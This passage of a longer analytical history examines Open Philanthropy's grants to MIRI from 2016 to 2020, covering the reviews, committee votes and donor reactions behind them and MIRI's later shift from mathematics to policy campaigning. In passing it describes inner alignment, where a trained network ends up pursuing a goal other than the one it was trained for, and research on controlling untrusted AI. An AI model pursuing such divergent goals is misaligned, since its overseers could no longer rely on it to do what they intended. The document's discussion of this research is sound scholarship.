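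Dewey agreed with much of this, including MIRI's complaints about existing theories such as AIXI. But he put the chance that MIRI's kind of theory would apply to early advanced AI at about 25%. He knew of no case in which researchers had used a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning to fix a real AI system or prevent a problem in one. The closest examples, AIXI and Solomonoff induction, did not seem to have been applicable. Two very accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered inspiration a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI claimed.

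He was also bothered that so few AI researchers supported the programme. He allowed that MIRI's position outside universities and its unusual writing style might put people off. But the 2016 referees had mostly described the papers accurately and thoughtfully, and AI researchers had taken up some of MIRI's other ideas. Taking this into account, he put the chance that a mature version of the research would significantly help at about 20%, assuming relatively little other work on AI safety.

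Other work was under way, and Dewey was most hopeful about training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Christiano had argued that such a system would not need a perfect understanding of human values, because even a vague one would be enough for it to infer that people do not want to die and that it should ask when it is unsure. Dewey thought MIRI's theory would add little to this approach, and lowered his estimate to about 10%.

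He still thought that someone should fund the research, because few others would and because even a 10% chance of helping with such an important problem is valuable. He did not want to lower his estimate to 1%, mainly because he respected the MIRI researchers who disagreed with him. But he thought MIRI was already about the right size for exploring the idea, and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

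### Replies to Dewey

Soares accepted Dewey's summary with some changes. He worried about early decisions that look minor and become very hard to undo. His example was how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, a choice from the early 1970s that still causes security flaws. He did not expect an advanced AI to need perfect code or a proof of safety. He worked on logical uncertainty because any AI that reasons about the real world will face it, not because he had a particular disaster in mind.

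On the lack of practical successes, Soares said that AIXI had added little because it combined ideas AI researchers already used. He thought the work of Claude Shannon, Turing and Judea Pearl better showed what basic theory could do. Their theories were useful, but examples picked after they succeeded do not show a funder how likely a new theory is to succeed.

Wei Dai suspected that Christiano's approach looked more promising only because fewer people had looked for flaws in it. Christiano answered that his proposals were more concrete and therefore easier to criticise. He also expected many of the same problems to affect MIRI's approach, since logical inductors could be unreliable in much the same way as other learning systems. Dai later pointed out that all four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers had a background in machine learning or favoured methods based on it. Another participant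 replied that nobody outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano, who had started with MIRI's approach and moved away from it. Dai listed several other people who knew it well, including Stuart Armstrong and Abram Demski.

Part of the trouble was that people defended the research for different reasons. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, later identified four. The least ambitious is that the research teaches people something useful about AI safety. Other supporters hope it will clear up basic confusions about what an agent is. Still others want a theory precise enough to build a safe AI from, or even to predict how any AI will behave, however it was developed. Dewey's doubts weaken the last two most. Soares mostly argued that clearer concepts would help in many small ways, which is more plausible but much harder for a funder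 to test.

### The October decision

Three months later Open Philanthropy announced that it was renewing its support for MIRI sooner than it had expected. It recommended a grant of $3.75 million over three years, again for general support, and aimed to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget. According to Good Ventures, MIRI expected to spend most of the money on salaries for researchers, research engineers and support staff.

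The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher whom Open Philanthropy did not name. The reviewer met three criteria:

1. The reviewer was interested in AI safety.
2. At least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers rated the reviewer as an outstanding researcher.
3. The machine learning community generally regarded the reviewer as outstanding.

Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone who met these criteria to a similar extent and was comparably excited about MIRI's technical research. The external reviewer who admired the self-reasoning paper was a specialist in logic, while the new praise came from someone whom Open Philanthropy's advisers and the wider machine learning field respected.

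Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the value of MIRI's research, based on the balance of its advisers' opinions and arguments. But it could now much more easily defend the statement that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how different it was from other work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy would not generally make such a large grant to a lab because of one review, but in MIRI's case the review added to the reasons it had given in 2016.

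The other new reason was that Open Philanthropy had made several more grants in AI safety since 2016, so it was less worried that a large grant to MIRI would look like too strong an endorsement.

The new grant came close to the level of funding that Open Philanthropy had rejected the year before:

| | Per year | Length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given in 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $500,000 |
| Rejected in 2016 | $1.5 million | Probably 2 years | $3 million |
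| Given in 2017 | $1.25 million | 3 years | $3.75 million |

MIRI would now receive two and a half times as much per year as before, and five-sixths of the yearly amount that Open Philanthropy had rejected. The total was probably larger than the rejected grant would have been, because the commitment was longer.

The decision does not fit well with what Open Philanthropy had said in 2016 about renewing its support. Impressive machine learning results or new benefits of another kind could have earned MIRI support beyond a second year, but Open Philanthropy mentioned neither in 2017. The review did strengthen the case for the research, but outsiders could not evaluate it because Open Philanthropy summarised the reviewer's enthusiasm without giving the arguments behind it. The three-year commitment also ran past the time when Open Philanthropy had planned to reassess MIRI thoroughly.

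### How much one review should count

With this review, Open Philanthropy had found one AI researcher who strongly supported MIRI's work, and Dewey's essay helps explain why that mattered. He believed that MIRI's decision theory work was good philosophy, even though few philosophers supported it, because a handful who had studied it seriously had convinced him. He had no similar reason to set aside the lack of support from AI researchers. He did not know how many strong supporters would change his mind, and said much would depend on who they were and why they were interested.

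Open Philanthropy also had better evidence than before that optimism about MIRI's research extended beyond MIRI and its friends. Dewey's estimate of 10% had depended heavily on his respect for MIRI's staff. A favourable opinion from an outstanding researcher in another field makes such an estimate more secure, even if it hardly changes the number.

Suppose outstanding researchers would be enthusiastic about 15% of valuable research programmes and 5% of worthless ones. These figures are invented, but they reflect how most good researchers are unexcited by most work. One enthusiastic review would then raise Dewey's estimate from 10% to 25%. But if five equally good researchers had also read the paper since his essay and been unexcited, the estimate would rise to only about 16%. Open Philanthropy did not say how many people it had asked, so its readers could not adjust for this.

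The review is also weaker evidence about the rest of MIRI's research, because logical induction was probably MIRI's best result. The reviewer's praise seems to have had little to do with new information about the theorem, since Dewey had already reviewed the result in 2016 and still arrived at 10% a year later. The reviewer may have seen something Dewey had missed, but Open Philanthropy did not explain what it was.

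The statement about a nontrivial chance is also too weak to settle the size of the grant. By Dewey's figures, the chance was already nontrivial before the review, but he was ambivalent about funding MIRI's expansion. To justify $1.25 million a year rather than $500,000, a funder needs some idea of what the extra money would achieve, since a second or third person working on a promising theory may help a great deal or very little.

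Still, the increase was not unreasonable for a funder willing to support projects that would probably fail. By late 2017 Open Philanthropy had good evidence on the quality of MIRI's results and was less worried about appearances. Of its main reasons for holding back in 2016, only the doubt about relevance to AI safety was largely unchanged.

They are a weaker justification for promising the money for three years. Open Philanthropy could have paid the higher amount for one year and asked two or three more researchers who met the same criteria to read the paper. Their time would have cost little compared with $3.75 million, and their answers would have shown whether the first reviewer's enthusiasm was unusual.

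## Later grants and what became of MIRI's research, 2018 to 2026

The 2017 grant was due to last until late 2020, but Open Philanthropy recommended more funding before then. In June 2018 it recommended $150,000 for a MIRI project to help programmers move into AI safety. According to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2018), MIRI would pay stipends so that people could leave their jobs and work on safety full time for three to six months. Two much larger grants for general support followed, in February 2019 and February 2020.

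### Two grants decided by averaging votes

The 2019 grant was $2,652,500 over two years, including money that Open Philanthropy added in November. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) lists alignment research, a summer fellows programme, workshops for computer scientists and internships among MIRI's plans.

MIRI (2020) announced that the next grant, $7,703,750 over two years, was its largest to date. Together with the rest of the 2019 grant, it gave MIRI $4.38 million a year, or about 60% of its expected budget. The 2016 grant had covered only about a quarter of MIRI's budget, which was much smaller then.

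According to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020), the foundation provided $6,243,750 of the new money. The other $1.46 million was supposed to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, who had agreed to finance some of Open Philanthropy's grants. Open Philanthropy later decided not to proceed with the partnership, and other funders covered his share.

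| Date | General support | Length | Published basis for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Referees' reports and a long explanation |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | One anonymous review, added to the 2016 reasons |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | A committee's averaged votes |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | A committee's averaged votes |

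The committee was an experiment in setting the size of grants to large recipients in the effective altruism community. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a small group of its staff and trusted outside advisers who already knew the organisations. Members read material the organisations submitted, met to discuss it, and each voted on how to divide a fixed budget, with the option of saving some of it. Open Philanthropy then averaged the votes.

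It chose averages over majority decisions to leave room for individual judgment. If five members vote to give a group $1 million, $1 million, $1 million, $2 million and $10 million, the average is $3 million, although four of the five wanted to give less. Averaging suits a funder who hopes for rare large successes, because one enthusiast can greatly increase a grant. It also means that the amount shows little about what most members thought.

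Open Philanthropy wrote in 2020 that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in its earlier explanations, using almost the same words as in 2019. In explaining the two grants, it mentioned no new referee, paper or theorem, and it did not mention the thorough reassessment it had planned in 2016 to make after two years. The committee's members may have known a good deal about MIRI privately, but Open Philanthropy admitted that it was not vetting these organisations as closely as it would have liked, and that individual donors sometimes thought it had investigated them more deeply than it had. These two grants made up about 71% of all the general support it gave MIRI.

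### The end of the support

The 2020 grant, which covered 2020 and 2021, seems to have been the last. In July 2025 Open Philanthropy still listed no later grant to MIRI, though it listed the earlier ones. Open Philanthropy closed the committee in February 2022 and gave its work to other teams. Neither organisation appears to have explained publicly why the support ended.

MIRI may not have needed more funding. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) reports a gift of cryptocurrency that MIRI sold for $15,592,829, more than all of Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI combined. The anonymous donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of it a year from 2021 to 2024, and the rest from 2025. Buterin, who invented the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave another $4.4 million. MIRI held no fundraiser between 2019 and 2025.

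Yudkowsky (2025) gave an account that reflects worse on the funder in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He recalled Open Philanthropy's staff telling him that two reports by their colleagues represented the views that would determine MIRI's chances of funding. In one, Ajeya Cotra gave a median date for transformative AI about 30 years away, and in the other, Joe Carlsmith put the risk of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%. Yudkowsky thought both figures absurdly reassuring, and asked people with inside knowledge to correct him if these views had not determined Open Philanthropy's funding decisions.

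The replies suggest that opinion around Open Philanthropy was more divided than he supposed. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, recalled that close advisers to Open Philanthropy had expected advanced AI within 10 to 20 years. A commenter on the Less Wrong copy of the post recalled a private talk given in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality because they feared speaking openly would attract people to AI without convincing them of its dangers. These are memories of private conversations, and nobody in the discussion provided a record of how Open Philanthropy had decided about MIRI.

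Believing that AI was far off would also have been an odd reason to stop funding MIRI. The advisers had said in 2016 that MIRI's theory would help least if deep learning succeeded soon, so a funder who expected a 30-year wait had more reason to pay for it. A low estimate of the danger is a better explanation, but it would have been an equally good reason to stop funding the other AI safety groups that Open Philanthropy kept supporting. And if Open Philanthropy did stop the grants because of either view, it did so only after February 2020, when it gave MIRI the largest one.

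### Research that outsiders could not see

Meanwhile MIRI had stopped publishing most of its work. In 2017 it began several new lines of research, which *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) described only in outline. The most ambitious was a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network, which makes many small adjustments to reduce the network's error. Soares thought that an AGI built on principles like those of existing systems would be too opaque for anyone to make safe. He wanted a method that was as widely applicable but produced results people could understand. MIRI's engineers wrote software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic.

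Soares described the aim as "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. His example was subtracting infinity from both sides of an equation, which confuses a ten-year-old and would have confused the best mathematician of 1700. Modern students avoid this confusion because later mathematicians worked out better concepts and passed them on.

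MIRI would now keep its results private unless it had a reason to release them. It feared, as Yudkowsky had before 2012, that they might help someone build a dangerous AI sooner. But the infinity example shows why this policy made such research hard for outsiders to judge. People can tell that a new concept has cleared up a confusion when they learn it and stop making the old mistakes, but outsiders can't test a concept this way if they have never seen it. Soares conceded that even MIRI had to judge its progress mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from working demonstrations.

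He gave outsiders one clue, writing that people who were unexcited by logical induction would probably be unexcited by the new work too. Most of Open Philanthropy's advisers had been unexcited by logical induction, with the notable exception of the reviewer behind the 2017 grant.

Soares also reported stumbling on a solution to the original version of the problem of a program that must trust its successor. This was the problem behind the reflection paper, so specialists could have judged a solution. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and said he was not spending much time writing papers.

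Private research can be reviewed. Open Philanthropy's advisers heard about logical induction in person and assessed it before MIRI wrote it up. They could have reviewed MIRI's private work the same way in 2019, under a promise of secrecy. The committee may have seen some private material, but Open Philanthropy did not say so.

By the end of 2019 MIRI had added eight researchers in two years and expected its next hire to bring the team to 20. That December it told donors that it was making steady progress but was disappointed with its concrete results so far. In February 2020 Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to MIRI.

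By December 2020 MIRI's leaders had given up on the approach. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky still had enough hope in it to make it their main work. They had lost hope partly because the work was going too slowly for the time they thought was left. Soares did not know whether the project had failed because they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some researchers left MIRI, some tried to rescue the project, and others looked for something new.

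This judgment did not cover Agent Foundations, which had continued alongside the private work. In the same update, MIRI praised two public theories. Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" are a way to describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and the world. Kosoy and Alex Appel's "infra-Bayesianism" is a theory of how to reason when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis one has considered. Kosoy's 2016 draft had drawn "very mixed" reviews from the referees, but a revised version came out in the *Journal of Applied Logics* that year. Other specialists therefore eventually found it worth publishing, but that does not show whether it helps with AI safety.

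### From mathematics to a campaign

In 2013 the institute had cut back its outreach to concentrate on mathematics, but ten years later it reversed those priorities. Malo Bourgon, who had become chief executive in 2023, wrote in a strategy update by MIRI (2024) that safety research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, but that the release of ChatGPT had made politicians and the public more willing to discuss the danger. MIRI would therefore press governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI and explain its reasons to a wide audience. It would also continue some research, but expected to give it lower priority than policy and communication.

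The research programme shrank accordingly. According to MIRI (2024), the first cuts came in late 2020 and 2021. By December 2025, according to MIRI (2025), it had a communications team and a governance team, and supported only "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research". It no longer had an Agent Foundations team. Its 2026 budget still included $2.3 million for "research", but this was mostly policy work, such as how to monitor computer chips and what an international agreement should contain.

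Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a *New York Times* bestseller in 2025. It argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. MIRI's governance team expanded a draft treaty from the book's website into a fuller proposal for an international agreement. MIRI reported that several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking, but said it was too early to judge the effect with confidence.

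MIRI did not know whether the donors who had funded its mathematics would also fund this. In December 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years and asked for $6 million. It had spent about $7.1 million that year and expected to have $10 million left. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that some 350 donors, more than half of them new, gave $1.8 million, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker in the same field, added $1.6 million. An anonymous supporter then gave $2.9 million.

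Soon afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million. His fortune had paid for most of the earlier grants, but this gift was bigger than any of them. By then MIRI did hardly any of the research his advisers had doubted. MIRI credited the money to Moskovitz himself and did not explain his reasons. These gifts roughly tripled its reserves.

Some smaller donors still wanted evidence of what their money would achieve. In a discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one asked for a list of outputs and costs over several years, and complained that MIRI had deliberately withheld most of its work. A MIRI employee answered that secrecy was not the main reason no such list existed, and that MIRI wanted donors who would fund a series of unusual experiments without a full justification of each. When pressed for examples, the employee called the Agent Foundations team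 a "slam dunk" whose ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee thought the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

### How the 2016 forecasts turned out

The 20-year period in the advisers' warning about deep learning ends in 2036. AI is not yet transformative, and Matthew Barnett noted in a reply to Yudkowsky's post that this is a demanding standard. Cotra's version requires the world economy to grow by 20% to 30% a year, instead of the current 2% to 3%. The advisers were right to worry about deep learning, but nobody can yet be sure whether they were right about the date.

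Open Philanthropy could have taken an early date more seriously in 2016. The philosopher Toby Ord recalled in the same discussion that he had asked colleagues at FHI in 2017 to plot when they expected AGI. The eight median dates ran from 2024 to 2079, and the middle of them was 2034. Anyone who accepted that date and assumed AGI would come from deep learning would have seen about a 50% chance of the case in which MIRI's theory helped least. Shorter timelines would have made the 2016 verdict on Agent Foundations harsher.

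MIRI's later conduct also supports the advisers. It spent three years looking for a substitute for gradient descent, which suggests it did not expect its theory to make ordinary neural networks safe. It then concluded that research was too slow. But MIRI was just as pessimistic about most other proposals for making AI safe, so its change of course does not support the machine learning research the advisers preferred.

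The record is weaker evidence about Dewey's estimate that the research had a 10% chance of helping significantly. Suppose an optimist had put the chance at 50%, and the two estimates seemed equally credible in 2017. If the research never helps significantly, the credibility of Dewey's estimate should rise only modestly, from 50% to about 64%, because Dewey gave that outcome a probability of 90% and the optimist gave it 50%. It is also not certain that the research will fail, since theorists still use logical induction.

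Open Philanthropy came closer to getting the indirect benefits it had hoped for. In 2016 it had expected its money to bring more technical people into AI safety, and MIRI's research team did grow. Some of the team's members later did influential work elsewhere. Evan Hubinger went to Anthropic, and Buck Shlegeris helped start Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they cannot be trusted. This is the kind of result Open Philanthropy had described, though both might have entered the field without MIRI.

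Hubinger also led a paper on what became known as inner alignment, with Garrabrant among his co-authors. Soares explained the problem by comparing training with evolution. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people came to want things that were only correlated with this, such as sweet food, and they now eat ice cream and use birth control. Similarly, a network trained to pursue one goal may end up pursuing another. This problem applies directly to deep learning, and MIRI counted the paper among the recent directions of Agent Foundations. The paper is the best evidence that the programme could produce something relevant to the AI that people built, although it has little in common with the papers the referees read.

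Open Philanthropy had also worried that MIRI's undiplomatic manner would put off mainstream researchers. The evidence is mixed. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, endorsed the 2025 book, but reviewers were polarised, and one critic in the fundraiser discussion complained that MIRI's staff reacted angrily to disagreement.

Most of the advisers stayed close to machine learning. Amodei and Olah helped found Anthropic in 2021, and Karnofsky joined the company in January 2025. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and later worked at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley.

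### What this says about the decisions

A grant can be a good decision even if it turns out badly, particularly when the funder expects most of its grants to fail. The 2016 grant looks like a good decision by this standard. Open Philanthropy predicted that the research would probably matter little, gave a modest sum mostly for other reasons, and got some of the indirect benefits it had hoped for.

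The three-year term of the 2017 grant looked worse within about a year, when MIRI stopped sharing most of its research. With yearly grants, Open Philanthropy could have made each renewal depend on a private review.

The 2020 grant is harder to defend on what Open Philanthropy published. MIRI had already said that its concrete results were disappointing, and a funder about to pay for 60% of its budget had good reason to ask a few specialists to review them. Nobody could have known in February 2020 that MIRI would abandon its main project by December, or that cryptocurrency donors would give it $20 million the next year. The committee may have had sound reasons for the amount, but Open Philanthropy published only the averaged figure. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the members thought failure was likely but the chance of success was worth $7.7 million, or did not look closely enough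 to see that failure was likely.

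## How the funder's judgment came to serve as a credential

In 2016 Open Philanthropy worried that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement, so it expected others to draw conclusions from its grants. It is harder to establish whether they did. Few of MIRI's donors explained their gifts in public, and those who did were unusually well informed. But some of them said what they thought of the evaluations, and MIRI published enough about its income to give a rough idea of whether other funding followed the grants.

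### Who followed the advice of 2012

Soon after Karnofsky advised donors to withhold money from SI, a Less Wrong user posted *How many people here agree with Holden*. Many of those who answered did agree, but few had changed what they gave. One found the analysis largely sound but wrote that it had hardly affected their donations. They had no way to evaluate SI's research and valued SI mainly for publicising the danger from AI. Two others were already doing what Karnofsky advised. One gave everything to a charity that buys mosquito nets, and would consider SI once it published more peer-reviewed work. The other had last given to a malaria charity that GiveWell recommended, and planned to keep following GiveWell.

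Others doubted that their own agreement was worth anything. One said it was like asking graduate students to settle a dispute between two senior economists. A programmer found Karnofsky more convincing than Yudkowsky, but admitted that this was due more to prior beliefs than to the evidence.

The thread is a small, self-selected sample, and the person who started it was openly sceptical of SI. It shows that many of SI's most interested readers felt unable to judge its work, which is when people need credentials, but not that they treated Karnofsky's opinion as one.

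Judging by SI's income, donors do not seem to have deserted it either. It took in $500,000 to $700,000 in the year before February 2011 and, as MIRI, about $1.6 million in 2015. In between, it sold the Singularity Summit and turned to mathematics, so it may have grown partly because it did some of what Karnofsky wanted. His advice could still have cost it money in 2012, which these figures do not cover.

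### How MIRI presented the 2016 grant

MIRI publicized both the 2016 grant and the reservations that came with it. When MIRI (2016) announced the grant, it told readers that this was not a full endorsement and that the referees' reports were "generally negative". In its autumn appeal for donations, MIRI listed the grant and logical induction as two big recent developments, then immediately discussed Open Philanthropy's disagreements with MIRI's approach. In the discussion under the appeal, Soares called the funder's explanation "definitely quite critical, and not an endorsement".

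By December MIRI was also citing the funder's grant investigators in its appeals to donors. A note added to MIRI's *Post-fundraiser update* (2016) directed donors to "external endorsements of MIRI as a good place to give this winter", and MIRI (2016) repeated the list on its fundraising page. The four endorsers were Daniel Dewey and Nick Beckstead, who had investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ben Hoskin. Dewey and Beckstead had since included MIRI among ten "reasonably strong options" for individual donors, a milder recommendation than "endorsement" suggests.

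These were the two men's personal suggestions, and MIRI was entitled to mention them. But a donor who saw the grant and the two recommendations might have counted three favourable judgments when there was only one. To use invented figures, suppose a donor thinks MIRI has a 10% chance of being an outstanding charity and doubles the odds for each endorsement. Four endorsements would raise the chance to 64%. If the four came from two independent assessments, the chance should rise to just 31%.

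The other two endorsers had some ties to MIRI. Cotton-Barratt worked at FHI, where Dewey and Beckstead had worked, and disclosed that he knew several of MIRI's staff. *MIRI December 2016 Newsletter* (Bensinger, 2016) recommended his post to donors who wanted "an outside perspective". Hoskin, an investment analyst, had been an intern at SI and had friends at MIRI.

### What the donors said

Cotton-Barratt was giving to MIRI for the first time, but not because of the grant. He somewhat agreed with Open Philanthropy's review but thought it had been quite unfair about MIRI's progress. He had talked with MIRI's researchers over about three years, and it had taken him more than a year to see the point of one idea they had tried to explain. He also thought other AI safety research had plenty of money but too few people, whereas MIRI had people it could hire and had just missed its fundraising target.

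He rejected Karnofsky's 2012 recommendation to withhold money to make MIRI change course, because it seemed rather uncooperative. He preferred to donate and tell MIRI his concerns. Muehlhauser, by then at Open Philanthropy but not involved in the grant, replied that he had donated that year too. His reasons and his reaction to his employer's review were very similar.

Hoskin tried to judge the research himself in *2017 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Evaluation*, published in December 2016, by comparing what MIRI, FHI and several other groups had produced that year with what they had spent. He called Open Philanthropy's verdict "somewhat equivocal" and noted that $500,000 was less than Open Philanthropy could have given but "rather more than the default, zero". He found its disclosures of personal relationships painful to read and complained that it had not compared MIRI with any other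 charity.

He also criticised the choice to review mainly newer employees' papers, arguing that new researchers may do well while the founders do less. An investor, he said, does not judge a company only by its fastest-growing division, because a company may expand to hide a weakness in its main business.

Hoskin found *Logical Induction* very impressive, although he admitted he had not really followed the mathematics of *Inductive Coherence*. He decided to give to both MIRI and FHI, with somewhat more going to MIRI, and wrote this decision in a simple cipher so that readers could make up their own minds first. The grant seems to have had little influence on his decision.

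Another donor, Peter (2016), reported in *The AI Safety Landscape* that he had made a modest gift to MIRI, his first since 2009, although he was unsure how valuable its work was. He thought MIRI could not have won the grant while mainstream researchers still considered its concerns far-fetched. In his view, then, the grant was partly a result of AI safety becoming respectable, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had done the most to make it so.

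### Whether other money followed

If the grant had worked as a simple credential, MIRI's other income should have risen in 2016. Instead it fell. These are the figures MIRI gave for 2015 and MIRI gave for 2016, except that the last row adds the $160,000 or so that later donors gave to close the gap in its fundraiser:

| Period | From Open Philanthropy | From everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
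| 2015 | $0 | $1.6 million | $1.6 million |
| 2016, to 11 November | $0.5 million | $1.23 million | $1.73 million |
| 2016, to 22 December | $0.5 million | About $1.4 million | About $1.9 million |

MIRI had expected $1.6 million to $2 million from other donors and fell $200,000 to $600,000 short. If the grant caused the whole shortfall, it displaced other donations worth between 40% and slightly more than 100% of its own value.

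With four days left, Soares was worried that the fundraiser had raised only about $384,000, which he put at 35% to 60% of what past years would suggest. He wondered whether donors expected Open Philanthropy to fund MIRI by itself, or thought it wanted them to give less. Lewis, the doctor who had criticised MIRI's research in the same discussion, offered a simpler explanation, that MIRI's enthusiastic donors had become less enthusiastic after a large and respected organisation published a mixed review. He also suggested that each donor might be waiting for somebody else to pay.

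Later events made the fall look less serious. Donations nearly doubled in the fundraiser's last week. MIRI had run one fundraiser in 2016 instead of two, and there was weak evidence in its records that people who usually gave in winter were waiting until then. Enough of them gave by 22 December for MIRI to reach its $750,000 target. The 2016 fundraiser itself raised $589,000, almost exactly as much as the 2014 fundraisers, so 2015 may have been an exceptional year.

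Peter thought regular donations had stagnated for another reason. People had once given to MIRI partly out of loyalty to one of two "tribes", those who feared AI and those who promoted it. He thought this motive had weakened now that mainstream researchers shared some of MIRI's concerns, and that other safety groups were competing for the money. The figures count against the idea that the grant quickly attracted new donors, but given Peter's explanation, they don't show that the review drove existing ones away.

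### The 2017 grant and the rise in donations

According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the increase in the second grant was conditional on MIRI being able to raise the other half of its budget from other donors. The grant of $1.25 million a year was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend each year from 2018 to 2020. Open Philanthropy usually avoided giving more than half of an organisation's money, because a group that depends on one funder can collapse when that funder leaves. It was open to giving more if MIRI could spend more and other donors also gave more.

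In December 2017, Hoskin considered how donors should interpret Open Philanthropy's grant to MIRI in *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity Comparison*. One could argue that Open Philanthropy was matching donations to MIRI dollar for dollar, though he saw "clearly game-theoretic problems" with that idea. The grant could also be a sign of quality to anyone who trusted Open Philanthropy's process. But if MIRI had already paid for its best projects, another dollar would now achieve less, which would be a reason to give elsewhere.

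The matching argument was weak for an ordinary donor that winter. Open Philanthropy had already committed the $3.75 million, and a gift of $100 would not automatically bring in another $100. It might help MIRI qualify for a future increase, but Open Philanthropy had said only that it was open to one.

Hoskin also saw a risk of counting the same evidence twice. *Logical Induction* was a large part of why he had recommended MIRI the year before, and Open Philanthropy had now increased its support largely because one reviewer admired the same work. He gave MIRI no further credit for the paper because he was assessing only the past year's research, which he found harder for an outsider to judge. He still made significant donations to MIRI and to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a much smaller group.

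Other donors gave much more that year. MIRI (2017) set fundraising targets of $625,000, $850,000 and $1.25 million, on top of Open Philanthropy's money, and passed the first before the fundraiser ended. A year later, MIRI credited its good 2018 to "donors' greatly increased support in 2017". One would expect this increase if the larger grant had reassured people.

But cryptocurrency also boomed in 2017, and *Timeline of AI safety* attributes a number of that year's gifts to MIRI to people who had become rich from it. Separate donors had offered to match up to $1 million in gifts to MIRI. The grant, the matching offer and the boom came within a few months of each other, and nobody appears to have asked the new donors which had influenced them. Some may have had the money because of the boom and chosen MIRI because of the grant.

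### How a judgment becomes a credential

Outsiders plausibly turn to a funder that has studied the research because they cannot judge it themselves. The funder publishes its reasons, which shows that it took the job seriously. Over time, readers may remember the size of the grant but forget the funder's reservations, and come to treat the grant itself as evidence of the work's quality.

Good evidence supports the first part of this account. Readers said in 2012 that they could not evaluate SI, and Open Philanthropy believed in 2016 that relatively few people clearly had the right background to evaluate MIRI's technical research. Cotton-Barratt, Hoskin and several commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum read and discussed Open Philanthropy's long explanation.

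The claim about memory is less accurate, at least for 2016. People remembered the comparison with an unsupervised graduate student. One prospective donor argued against Open Philanthropy's conclusions, then reread the document and realized he had forgotten that the comparison covered only the papers under review, and had misremembered which papers those were. So readers did forget the qualifications, but in this case that made the verdict seem harsher than it was.

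The reservations got even less attention in 2017, when there was less to read. Open Philanthropy still wrote that its advisers' opinions and arguments left it sceptical of the value of MIRI's research, and MIRI reprinted that sentence in its own announcement. But Hoskin's summary a month later mentioned the impressed reviewer and left out the sceptical advisers. Hoskin was one of MIRI's most careful readers, so others probably remembered even less. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* now lists Open Philanthropy among its largest contributors. As is normal for such a list, it doesn't give the funder's reasons, so a newcomer won't learn them there.

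The best evidence that a grant changed someone's mind comes from Lewis, MIRI's sternest public critic. He had called the 2016 review damning, and lost his bet when Open Philanthropy gave MIRI the larger grant. In a joking comment, he then took some comfort in the thought that MIRI was doing better on a crucial problem "than I had supposed". The funder's decision changed his opinion; he did not mention rereading *Logical Induction* or finding a new argument for it.

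Lewis had bet on the funder's opinion because he thought it was informative, so it was reasonable for him to take it into account. But the new information was a single anonymous review, and anyone later persuaded because even Lewis had changed his mind would be relying on that review at third hand.

There is also evidence to the contrary. *Where I Am Donating in 2024* appeared more than four years after Open Philanthropy's last known grant to MIRI, and it still listed MIRI among its author's top five candidates for a donation. By then MIRI was mainly campaigning, which donors can judge without being able to follow mathematical proofs.

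### A field with few funders

A funder's opinion matters more when there are few other funders. *AI Extreme Risk Philanthropic Sector* describes the people and organisations that try to reduce extreme AI risks through private philanthropy as a loose set of communities with a distinctive culture. In a field like this, donors, researchers and the people who discuss their work online often know each other.

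Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues made a stronger argument in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024). They studied the field's web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions, and concluded that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. People who recruit for the field also help decide what it counts as good evidence.

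MIRI's history fits much of this description. SI founded Less Wrong, where Karnofsky published his criticism and SI published its answers. Donors argued about the 2016 review on a forum for effective altruists, and MIRI's list of external endorsers came from the same circle. Hoskin pointed out in 2017 that Beckstead was an officer of Open Philanthropy and also managed the Long-Term Future Fund, through which smaller donors could support work on AI safety. A donor who gave to the fund to get a second opinion would therefore still have relied on Beckstead's judgment. Hoskin admired Beckstead and called him probably the field's most important source of funding, but did not want the field's health to depend on one person.

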